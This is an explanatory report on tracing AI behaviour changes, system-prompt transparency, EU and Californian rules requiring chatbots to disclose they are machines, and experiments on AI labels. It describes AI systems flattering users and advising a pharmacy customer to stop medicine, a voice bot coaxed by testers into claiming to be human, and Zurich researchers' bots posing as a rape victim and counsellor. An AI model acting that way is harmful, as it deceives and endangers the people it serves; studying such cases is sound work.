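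### The records an investigator needs

To connect a change in behaviour to its cause, an investigator needs at least five records:

- the model version that produced each reply
- the prompt version, including anything that other code added before the text reached the model
- what changed in training, such as new data, new reward signals or different weightings
- who approved each change, which test results they had seen and who objected
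- when each change took effect and ended, in each product, in a stated time zone

Suppose a pharmacy's assistant starts telling customers that they can stop taking prescribed medicine. The earliest bad reply in the saved conversations is from 11:40 on Wednesday. All the bad replies are in the phone app and none are on the website. The company has this change log:

| Time | Change | Where | Model | Prompt | Approved by |
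|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | New model, with a reward for user ratings | App and website | M7 to M8 | P21 | Release manager; one tester objected |
| Tuesday 16:30 | Search tool covers more medical pages | Website | M8 | P21 | Search team |
| Wednesday 11:10 | New instruction to match the customer's tone | App | M8 | P21 to P22 | No record |
| Wednesday 14:00 | Faster servers | App and website | M8 | No change | Operations team |

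The investigator can rule out the servers, which came after the first bad reply, and the search tool, which only changed on the website. The new model had been running for two days without trouble and still works properly on the website. That leaves the instruction about tone, but it may only be harmful in combination with the new model. To find out, the investigator puts the same 100 customer messages through all four combinations and counts the bad replies:

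| | Prompt P21 | Prompt P22 |
|---|---|---|
| Model M7 | 2 | 4 |
| Model M8 | 3 | 41 |

The instruction and the new model each do little harm without the other. Deleting the instruction would stop the bad advice that afternoon, but the new model would still agree with customers too readily whenever a prompt encouraged it. The company should therefore also look at the reward and find out why nobody recorded an approval for the instruction. Without the log, it would probably have blamed Monday's model, the biggest change of the week, and spent a day restoring the old one.

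### Who could check the companies' accounts

Anyone could see that ChatGPT had become more flattering, but only OpenAI could examine the reward signals and the testers' comments. OpenAI wrote only that the changes "may have played a part". It did not report training the model again without the new signal to see whether the flattery went away, which would have been the most convincing experiment. OpenAI admitted that it had gone ahead despite its testers' doubts, and this makes its account more believable, since a company has little reason to invent such an admission. But OpenAI could still be wrong about the technical cause.

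Outside developers who build Grok into other software can write their own system prompts for it, so they could have tested xAI's July account a little further by adding the three instructions and looking for the same behaviour. If the behaviour had not appeared, they would have learned little, because the bot on X also took in whole threads of posts and ran on different code.

They could also search the prompt history on GitHub. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* points out that the instruction about not being afraid to offend people had never appeared there. This is consistent with xAI's explanation that old code had added the instruction, but it also means that less than two months after xAI promised to publish every change, the public prompt differed from the one the bot was using. People who relied on the public prompt blamed the wrong line, or at best found only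 part of the cause.

xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison suggested publishing each new prompt automatically. That would have caught a forgotten update, but perhaps not text that other code added later. A better check would be to calculate a checksum, like the one that identified Tesla's missing crash file, from the complete text that the model receives. xAI could compare it with the checksum of the approved prompt and raise an alarm when they differ. In July this might have caught the fault within minutes.

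### Whether xAI kept publishing Grok's prompts

For a while the public record was useful. A week after the July incident, xAI found that Grok 4 was searching for Musk's opinions when users asked what it thought. xAI changed the prompts in response, and Willison could link to the exact changes. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found that the repository covered the main Grok chatbot, the bot on X and several other uses. Of the companies it compared, only xAI and Anthropic published the system prompts of their leading chatbots.

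The published prompts were never complete. 404 Media reported that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for a set of AI personas, including a romantic companion, a therapist and a "crazy conspiracist". The institute's list of what xAI had published does not include these personas. Anthropic's published prompts also leave out the descriptions of the tools that Claude can use.

In September 2026 the GitHub page of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) showed that the company had updated other repositories that month but had not updated its prompt repository since 18 November 2025. In the meantime it had released at least one new flagship model, Grok 4.6, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). It seems very unlikely that the company was still using the old prompts unchanged. By April 2026 Willison (2026) was describing Anthropic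 as the only major AI lab that published its chatbots' system prompts.

The lapse mattered in March 2026, when X was investigating Grok for racist posts again, according to OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). Outsiders had a recent prompt to examine in July 2025, but this time the latest one available was almost four months old.

Changing a system prompt without publishing it also makes the company's safety tests harder to interpret. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports tests of the model with the system prompt then used in the product, so the results apply to that combination. If xAI later changed the prompt without publishing it, nobody outside the company could tell whether the results still held. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models partly addresses this by having signatories include the system prompt in a report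 on each model. However, that report goes to regulators, and users spotted the problem in February 2025.

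## Europe's rule that people must be told they are dealing with a machine

Most people who used ChatGPT or Grok knew that they were dealing with a machine, but the restaurant and salon employees who answered calls from Google's Duplex in 2018 apparently did not. Duplex phoned businesses on a user's behalf to book a table, make an appointment or ask about holiday opening hours. Leviathan and Matias (2018) announced it in *Google Duplex* on 8 May 2018, with recordings of calls that they described as conversations with real businesses.

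### Duplex and California's bot law

Google had worked hard to make Duplex sound human. The software added "hmm" and "uh" while it was processing, because Google's user studies had found that these made conversations sound more natural. It could answer a simple "hello?" in less than a tenth of a second, and it sometimes waited longer than necessary before replying to a complicated sentence. On disclosure, Leviathan and Matias wrote only that transparency was important and that Google would experiment with the right approach over the coming months.

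The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called it "horrifying" that Google's assistant pretended to be human while the audience at the company's conference cheered, according to Fortune (2018). Within days Google promised to build disclosure into the product, and it described the calls as an early technology demo in a statement that NDTV quotes. The calls may not have been typical. Android Authority's *Were those Google Duplex AI calls edited or faked?* (2018) reports that *Axios* noticed the employees in the recordings never named their business or asked for contact details, and that Google would not say whether it had edited or staged anything.

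California passed a law on bots that September, but it was not a response to Duplex. The California Legislature had received the bill on 5 February, three months before the demonstration. The law took effect on 1 July 2019 and is narrow. Under the California Legislature's *Bots* (2018), a person breaks it only if all of these are true:

- they use an automated online account to communicate with someone in California
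- they intend to mislead that person about the account's artificial identity
- they do so to deceive the person knowingly about the content of the communication
- their aim is to bring about a sale or influence a vote

Anyone who discloses that the account is a bot escapes liability. The law would probably not have covered the Duplex calls. A phone call is not obviously an online account, and the request for a table was genuine, so there was no deception about the content. Victims also cannot sue under the law itself, according to Mondaq, although they may try to use California's unfair competition law.

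A 2025 bill, AB 410, would have gone much further. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Bots* explains that the bill would have required any bot that a reasonable person could mistake for a human to identify itself at first contact and answer truthfully when asked. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that applying the rule to all bots, rather than only deceptive ones, served no significant interest and violated the right to free speech. The committee replied that a bot could still say anything as long as people knew it was a bot. This seems a good answer for a language model, whose sentences nobody wrote in advance. It is weaker for a simple program that repeats its author's words, and the committee accepted that some bots might be close enough to a person's message to raise the free speech problem.

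The bill was still a proposal in April 2026, according to a database entry for the California Legislature's *California AB 410* (2025). But Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026) reports that a new state law will require large businesses to disclose AI chatbots from 2027, which may fill part of the gap.

### The four duties in Article 50

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It applies whether or not anyone intends to deceive, and it covers more than sales and votes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, give the most detailed account of what it requires. The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can settle what the Act means, but regulators will probably start from them.

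| Paragraph | Who must act | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider | Design the system so that people learn they are interacting with AI | The interaction is obviously with AI |
| 50(2) | Provider | Put machine-readable marks on AI-made images, video, audio and text, and make them detectable | Help with standard editing; changes that are not substantial |
| 50(3) | Deployer | Tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by physical characteristics | None beyond the exception for criminal investigations |
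| 50(4) | Deployer | Disclose deepfakes, and AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest | Text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility; lighter rules for art and satire |

All four duties have an exception for systems that the law authorises to detect or investigate crime, such as an undercover AI agent. A police chatbot that lets the public report crimes still has to identify itself.

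The first duty would have applied to Duplex. The European Commission says this duty is meant to let people make informed decisions about what a system tells them and to stop them from relying on it too much. The provider must build the notice into the system instead of leaving it to each customer.

### What counts as direct interaction

A system interacts with someone if each can respond to the other. A single question and answer is enough, and the system can start the exchange. The duty doesn't cover spam filters, translation tools or programs that recommend films, because they don't interact with anyone in this sense. It also doesn't cover out-of-office emails or menus that follow fixed rules, because these don't count as AI under the Act.

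The interaction must also be direct, meaning the person receives the output from the system itself and not through another human. Messages between two AI systems don't count if they are not intended to reach a person.

### When the notice is due and what it must look like

People must get the notice by their first interaction with the system. Each person has their own first interaction, so telling one member of a household does not cover the others. The European Commission expects at least one notice at the start of each session and thinks a single prominent one will usually be enough.

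Reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier situations. These include conversations with children or elderly people; advice on money, law or health; complaint handling; and AI companions that people may become attached to. The system must also disclose that it is a machine whenever someone asks or seems confused about it.

The Commission lists several kinds of notice that are inadequate on their own:

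- a statement in the terms and conditions or in a manual
- a vague word such as "assistant"
- a general line such as "Services on this website use AI"
- a purely technical one such as "this system uses LLMs"
- a watermark that only software can read
- a tone at the start of a phone call, without words

People who see the same banner everywhere stop noticing it, so the guidelines ask providers to fit the notice to the context.

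### When the "obvious" exception applies

A provider does not have to tell people they are dealing with a machine if this is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". European consumer law uses a similar test. The provider has to work out who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside its target market, and then consider what an average member of that audience would realise.

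The European Commission wants this exception limited to cases where there is "almost no doubt left" that a person is dealing with a machine. People who know that chatbots exist may still fail to recognise one, especially if it has a human-sounding voice or a photograph of a person. The exception covers a coding assistant open only to professional developers and a computer-controlled character in a single-player video game. It does not cover a helpdesk chatbot or a robotic pet that looks and behaves much like a real animal.

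A provider cannot rely on the exception for obvious cases if the general public can use the system and some of those people are children or have disabilities that make it less obvious to them that they are dealing with an AI. Read strictly, this excludes almost every consumer product, including chatbots that people open because they want to talk to an AI. Yet the guidelines count AI built into home appliances as obvious, although children and elderly people live with those too. That is reasonable for a washing machine that answers questions about washing, since people are unlikely to mistake it for a person. The safest course for most companies is to give the notice anyway, since a line of text is easy to add.

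### A shop's chatbot

Suppose an online shop's chat window shows a photograph of a smiling woman and the words "Hi, I'm Emma, your assistant". The shop cannot claim that Emma is obviously artificial, because anyone can open the page and the photograph suggests she is human. The greeting is also inadequate, because it doesn't say that Emma is an AI system. For questions about delivery times, it would probably be enough to put the line "You are chatting with an AI system" beside the text box, visible before the first reply.

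A customer who complains about a broken kettle should probably get a reminder, because complaints are on the Commission's list of riskier situations. If the customer asks whether Emma is a real person, the chatbot has to answer that it is an AI. If employees and the chatbot take turns in a conversation, the customer must be able to tell which replies came from the chatbot.

The system's provider has to build in the notice. If the shop developed the chatbot itself and runs it under its own name, the shop is the provider. If it uses a finished product that a software company sells under its own name, the software company is the provider.

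### A human agent who sends AI drafts

At another shop, an employee called Daniel answers customers by email. An AI system drafts each reply, and Daniel reads it, checks it against the order, corrects it and sends it. The shop doesn't have to tell customers about the AI, because the European Commission exempts AI outputs that a human has "properly reviewed and sent" as the main person the customer is dealing with.

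The exemption does not apply just because an employee could have stepped in. Suppose the shop now expects Daniel to send 120 replies an hour. He has 30 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to read the customer's message, let alone check the order. He can do little more than click to send the drafts, so the shop should probably disclose the AI.

The guidelines do not set a minimum time for review or say how much an employee must change, and a good draft may need no changes. Published text faces a stricter standard under Article 50(4). William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), a law firm's summary, says this review means examining the substance, including checking facts. A regulator might apply that standard to emails, though it would be demanding for a message about a late parcel.

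The customer cannot tell whether Daniel took care over an email or rushed it, because his name is on it either way. Only the shop's records could show the difference, for example through how long each draft was open before he sent it. Without such records, the exemption relies largely on trust.

### An AI agent that books a table by phone

The third example is a modern version of Duplex. It involves an AI agent, a system that can carry out tasks by itself using tools such as a web browser or a phone line. A diner, Ms Novak, asks her agent to book her a table for Friday, and the agent phones a restaurant.

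According to the European Commission, the agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. It might begin, "I'm an AI system calling for Ms Novak". The Commission includes the second part because people should know who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for what it does.

This goes further than the Commission's summary of Article 50(1), which mentions only that people must learn they are interacting with an AI system. A court might decide that the Act does not also require the agent to name whom it is acting for. But the name is probably more useful to the restaurant than knowing that a machine made the booking, because it gives the restaurant someone to contact if nobody turns up on Friday. It is less clear whom the agent should name if it belongs to a booking website acting for a diner.

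The harder problem is that the provider may not know whom its agent will contact. A company that sells a general-purpose agent cannot foresee whether a customer will use it to sort files or to phone a restaurant. Even for Ms Novak's simple request, the agent might fill in a form that no human reads, send an email that may or may not reach a person, or make the phone call.

When a provider cannot tell in advance whether its agent will reach a person, the guidelines require the provider to build disclosure into the agent's architecture and to instruct the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to reach one. For phone calls, the calling software could play a spoken notice before the model can say anything. An unnecessary notice to an automated mailbox does no harm, so it makes sense to give one when in doubt.

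Instructing a bot to disclose that it is an AI is a weak safeguard on its own. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a *WIRED* test of a voice bot from the company Bland AI, in a mock call from a dermatologist's office. The bot had such instructions, but the testers easily got it to claim to be human. If the disclosure had been fixed in the software, the person on the line would still have heard it, at least at the start of the call.

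An opening announcement would not stop the model from lying later if the employee asks whether it was a joke. The committee similarly says that an announcement is simple to program, but that preventing false answers afterwards takes adversarial testing, in which people or programs try many ways to provoke one. Phone calls pose a further difficulty, because if the employee hands the phone to a manager, who has not heard the announcement, the agent has to recognise that the voice has changed.

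The agent should also identify itself to Ms Novak at important steps, such as when it asks for her authorisation or reports the result. The guidelines suggest that an agent could eventually prove its identity and authority with electronic credentials, which would help a restaurant confirm that Ms Novak really sent it. The agent's word alone can't prove this, since a prankster's agent could say the same thing.

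### California's reminders to minors

California has a separate law for companion chatbots, SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025. *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a person's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, so it would not affect Emma.

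California's companion chatbot law requires a notice to adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. The law does not explain how to apply this test, and Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) advises companies to consider giving the notice even when they expect most people to realise the chatbot is not human. A Californian who sues has to argue that a reasonable person would have been fooled, whereas in the EU the provider has to show that it is obvious the chatbot is artificial.

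An operator that knows a user is a minor must always tell the minor that they are talking to an AI. During a continuing conversation, it must also remind the minor at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of the bill would have required these reminders that the chatbot is not human for every user.

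A fixed interval is easier to program and check than the European guidelines' standard of "likely to be necessary". But with a three-hour interval, the operator never has to send a timed reminder to a fourteen-year-old who talks to a companion for two hours and fifty minutes every evening. Under the European guidelines, each evening's session would start with a notice. The Californian reminder also depends on the operator knowing the user's age, and many children don't give their real age.

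The state has since tried to close that gap. In September 2026 the governor signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The law also limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The three-hour reminder may change as a result, because the California Legislature's *SB 1119* appears to remove the provisions on minors from the older law and sets out children's safety rules in a new chapter.

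### Penalties and enforcement

A company that breaks Article 50 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The maximum fine would be €60 million for a group with a turnover of €2 billion and €120,000 for a small firm with a turnover of €4 million. EU institutions can also be fined up to €750,000.

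National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of ordinary products, do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Anyone affected can complain to an authority, and authorities can also investigate without a complaint. In California, a person injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue the operator for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. The threat of a lawsuit may matter more to a small operator than a regulator that might never investigate it.

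The Digital Omnibus gave providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to start marking AI-made content, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) confirms. That period has now ended. Providers got no extra time for the duty to identify chatbots and agents. Images and videos made before 2 August don't need marks or labels, but AI-written text on a matter of public interest needs a label if someone publishes it after that date without proper review.

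As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a fine or a decision under Article 50. This is not surprising, because the article has applied for only four months, and it is weak evidence of how many companies comply.

### What the notice leaves out

The employee who takes Ms Novak's booking learns that an AI is calling and for whom. She does not learn from the notice how often such agents get the date wrong, and the notice would be the same for a carefully tested system as for a bad one. Experiments would be needed to find out whether she would double-check the booking after hearing it. She also does not learn why the agent picked her restaurant, whether a company is keeping a recording of her voice, or where the company has sent the recording.

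Other laws cover some of this. The European Commission points out that data protection law has its own rules on what people must be told about how their data is used. Consumer law requires a trader to describe the main characteristics of a service before a customer signs up, which for an AI companion may include the fact that it is AI. That helps Ms Novak when she subscribes to the agent, but it doesn't help the employee, who isn't buying anything.

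A system can also affect people without interacting with them. The first duty in Article 50 would not have helped CK, the Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract over her credit score, because the scoring system sent its result to the phone company and never interacted with her.

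## Experiments on what people do when told they are dealing with a machine

Laws that require chatbots to identify themselves assume that people will do something useful with the information. Researchers have tested this by telling some people that they are dealing with a machine and telling others that it is a human, or nothing at all. The results look contradictory until one separates four outcomes. Suppose a leaflet in favour of flu vaccination carries the line "Written by AI":

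- **Noticing:** the reader sees the line and believes it.
- **Trust:** the reader thinks the leaflet is less accurate, or its source less competent.
- **Persuasion:** the leaflet changes the reader's opinion of the vaccine less than it would have without the line.
- **Action:** the reader becomes less likely to get vaccinated.

Someone might notice the line, distrust the leaflet a little and still book an appointment.

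### Purchases, cooperation and replies

In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a tightly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker, and measured purchases. The customers came from a financial services company, according to the publisher's press release (INFORMS, *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*). Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself at the start, purchases fell by about 80%, which implies that it sold slightly less than an inexperienced worker.

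Customers who were told they were talking to a chatbot thought it knew less and had less empathy. Luo and colleagues attribute this to prejudice, since the chatbots were objectively competent. The drop in sales was smaller when the chatbot identified itself late in the call, and among customers with experience of AI. But a lost sale costs the company money and doesn't necessarily hurt the customer. One purpose of a notice is to let people hang up if they don't want to discuss their money with a machine, and a late notice takes away much of that choice.

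In an experiment from the same year, disclosure did seem to leave the people who received it worse off. In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players separately choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain more in that round by exploiting a partner who cooperates. Participants played at least 50 rounds with either a person or a learning program. The researchers told about half of them the truth about their partner and the rest the opposite, to separate the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of the label.

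People cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% of the time with humans. But believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points, whether the partner was really a bot or a human. This cancelled the bot's advantage, and 50 rounds of experience with a cooperative bot did not restore it. Telling another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot like a human made no difference either. People who cooperated more also tended to earn more, so distrusting bots probably cost participants money.

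Both experiments predate ChatGPT, and people may now be more relaxed about dealing with bots. A more recent field experiment found smaller effects, though it also required much less of people. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, gave Reddit users a symbolic award worth one dollar, either from an account that looked human or from one whose message began "I'm a bot, beep boop". Across 2,442 observations, which included a group that got no award, people were less likely to reply to the bot. Neither account's awards made them post more. People posted less after a bot told them they had won the award in a lottery, but the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for the number of them, so this could be chance.

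### Labels on persuasive writing

Labels seem to have less effect on persuasion than on phone sales, perhaps because a reader can judge a written argument without knowing who wrote it, while a customer buying over the phone has to rely on the caller. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message in its favour and rated it again. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, on topics such as geoengineering and pay for college athletes. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

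Among participants who were told that an AI had written the message, 94.6% believed it. Without a label, 39% thought the author was human, 31% thought it was an AI, and the rest were unsure. The messages shifted support by 9.74 points on average. The shift was 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label, but this difference was not significant (the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.73 points smaller to 1.96 points larger). Even at the lower end of that interval, the label would have reduced the message's effect by less than a fifth. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it. But older participants were persuaded less by messages labelled as AI-written than by messages labelled as human-written.

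The conditions favoured the message, though. Few participants had firm views on these policies, and the messages relied on evidence and expert opinion. The label also credited an "expert" AI model, which is more flattering than a plain notice. Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to matter more for messages that sound more personal and human.

A larger experiment by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, which showed 3,861 people a news article with or without an AI label, did find an effect on trust. According to *Does labeling content as AI-made hurt trust?* (2026), a summary by the marketing company Copper Sun, the label made people rate the article as less accurate and lowered their interest in its topic, but hardly changed their support for the policy.

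Earlier results were mixed too. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 research survey, describes an experiment in which people considered an AI source less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. In another, people judged arguments labeled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical ones labeled as human-written. Such judgments measure trust more than persuasion, because people can call an argument weak and still be moved by it. An AI label might even help in some cases. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, suggests that arguments people tune out from a human may seem more credible from an AI.

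Pictures are different because people use them as evidence. *AI labels changed how consumers judged food images in three experiments* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that people said they were less likely to buy food when its picture was labelled as AI-generated, especially if the food was expensive. This is sensible, since an invented picture is a poor guide to the food a buyer will get. However, the experiments measured only intentions, since nobody ordered any food.

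### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta". Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there, when the forum had 3.8 million users. The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025.

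The researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how language models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, another model selected one through a knockout tournament, and one of the researchers' accounts posted it after a delay. For some posts, a model first inferred the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments.

| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta |
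|---|---|
| AI, using guesses about the author | 18% |
| AI, using only the post | 17% |
| AI, trained on replies that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human | 3% |

The comparison behind the striking gap between AI and human replies is not quite fair. The human figure covers every direct reply, including careless ones, while each AI reply had been chosen over 15 others. The researchers also discarded posts that users later deleted, leaving 478 of 1,061 posts. Profiling the people who wrote the posts made no measurable difference. Because no users knew they were talking to an AI, the experiment cannot show what a label would have changed.

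Many of the replies also relied on false identities. Accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% claimed some identity or personal experience. We therefore can't tell how many of the AI's deltas were due to its arguments rather than its false identities.

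The researchers told the forum's moderators only after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April 2025. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. They said that they had checked every comment for harm, that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rule, and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. Ho reports that the university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants and follow the platform's rules. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

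Researchers can learn a lot from bots that are disclosed as AI, though they cannot use them to measure secret persuasion. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025), a study partly funded by the University of Zurich, found that the bot drew out a wider range of arguments even when people knew it was an AI. Researchers can also deceive people who have agreed to take part in a study. Gallegos and colleagues told some participants that a human had written an AI's message, but the participants had consented to the experiment and learned the truth at the end.

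The Zurich researchers decided not to publish their results. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the ethics committee planned a stricter review process, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit banned the accounts and considered legal action. The figures still circulate because Retraction Watch kept a copy of the summary.

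### Whether people are owed disclosure that changes nothing

If a label would have made no difference to the number of deltas, the researchers could say that the users lost nothing, because the quality of an argument does not depend on who makes it.

This defence fails for the invented identities, because readers have to take a rape survivor's word for what happened, whereas they can judge an argument about teachers' pay on its merits. It is a better defence of replies that only gave reasons. For those, the case for disclosure depends on autonomy, a person's right to make their own choices. The users had chosen to spend their time arguing with people. "People do not come here to discuss their views with AI", the moderators wrote in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). A user who would have found a labelled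 bot equally convincing might still have preferred not to talk to it, or not to tell it something private, but the researchers made that choice for them.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found a drawback to disclosure in their own experiment, but they still conclude that only the people who would be deceived can decide to accept deception, because anything else would violate their autonomy and dignity. They add that people can't decide this case by case, because a bot that asks permission to pass as human reveals that it is a bot. People would have to agree on a policy in advance, as orchestras did when they began to audition musicians behind a screen. But the screen also protected musicians from discrimination, and bots need no such protection. One online community, r/ChangeMyView, had already adopted the opposite policy by banning AI-generated comments.

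In Nature Middle East (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt proposes a right to know when one is dealing with a machine, in most situations or at least in those where the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. The broader right fits the argument from autonomy better, since people can object to a conversation that does them no harm.

Undisclosed bots also affect people who never meet one. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked, in a post that Retraction Watch quotes, whether the forum's users would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. If they don't, a real survivor who tells her story there will face more suspicion. An experiment that compares labelled with unlabelled messages would miss this loss of trust, so a finding that labels make no difference is incomplete.

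### Reminders to people attached to a chatbot

Some laws also require companion chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not human. In February 2026 Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in an opinion paper that this might not help and could do harm. Their case, which UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises, has three parts:

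- People in relationships with chatbots already know that their companions aren't human, and they become attached anyway.
- Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them. Reminding them could encourage more confiding, which deepens attachment.
- A reminder could make an isolated person feel lonelier. In the worst case, it could encourage thoughts of suicide as a way of joining the chatbot. One young person who died by suicide had expressed that wish in a final message.

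In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 students exchanged answers to questions for 15 minutes with an unseen partner, whose answers came from either a person or an AI. When the students discussed personal topics and believed that the partner was human, they felt closer to the AI than to real people. Telling them that the partner was an AI reduced the closeness but did not remove it.

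The second point is more doubtful. Kleinert's students wrote shorter answers when they thought they were writing to an AI. In an experiment with 22 adults, people revealed more to a chatbot that researchers had introduced as human, according to PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*. But these people had only just met their partners, and someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year may react differently. The third point is plausible and serious. The young person's message shows a wish to join the chatbot, but it doesn't show that a reminder caused that wish.

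Supporters of reminders can point to earlier research, cited in *I am here for you* (2025), in which telling adults and young children that a system isn't human made them less likely to treat it as human and to trust it. Undark (2025) published an opinion piece in favour of frequent reminders and of having chatbots direct users who show signs of self-harm to human support. The second measure seems more useful to a person in crisis than the reminder.

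Nobody appears to have run a trial of repeated reminders with people who are already attached to a chatbot, so both sides are extrapolating. A good trial would test the reminder separately from any suggestion to take a break. California's law combines the two, so if users spent less time with their companions, it would be hard to tell which had caused the change. The trial would need to measure both distress and hours of use, and to have human help available.

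The objection applies mainly to reminders that users didn't ask for. It is much weaker against a notice at the start or a truthful answer to a user who asks whether the companion is real. The truth may hurt, but a false answer would leave the user to build a relationship on a false belief.

### What disclosure can protect against

Disclosure is most useful against harms that depend on people mistaking a machine for a human. A bot labeled as AI could not have passed as a rape survivor on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView. Customers told at the start of a call that the caller is a machine can hang up, and people who would share a secret only with another person can keep it to themselves.

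Disclosure does much less to prevent harms that don't depend on people mistaking a machine for a human. A misleading argument can still mislead a reader who knows that an AI wrote it, and a lonely person can become dependent on a companion they know is artificial. About three-quarters of the Zurich comments that Jaidka and Ahmed analysed appealed to outside sources such as laws and research reports. An AI label would not have told readers whether those sources existed or supported the argument. Jaidka and Ahmed therefore want auditors to examine how AI systems make themselves seem credible.

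Disclosure also depends on the honesty of whoever runs the bot. The forum's ban did not stop the Zurich researchers, who reported that no user ever said they suspected the comments came from an AI. If honest operators label their bots, readers may assume that anything without a label is human, which would help dishonest operators. Platforms therefore need ways to detect undisclosed bots as well as rules against them.

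Even an accurate label would not have shown the forum's users that a model had used their old posts to guess their ethnicity and politics.

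## Training data: an open image dataset compared with closed ones

People whose words or pictures end up in an AI model's training data rarely find out, and outsiders can seldom check what else the data contain. LAION-5B was an exception, because anyone could download this index of billions of online images and search it. A research team searched it in autumn 2023 and found links to photographic child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported the discovery that December for the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied misuse of the internet. By then, developers had trained popular image generators on parts of the index.

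Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher, founded the non-profit LAION in 2021, according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026). Its researchers started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extracted each image's address and the short description that many websites attach to their pictures. The resulting index had more than 5.85 billion entries but contained no images (LAION, 2023), so anyone who wanted to train a model had to download the pictures from the original websites.

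### Matching images by fingerprint

Researchers are not allowed to look through billions of pictures for images of child abuse, but they can use fingerprints to find known ones. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from an image. Child protection organisations keep lists of fingerprints of the abuse images they have identified, so a program can recognise those images without a researcher having to look at them.

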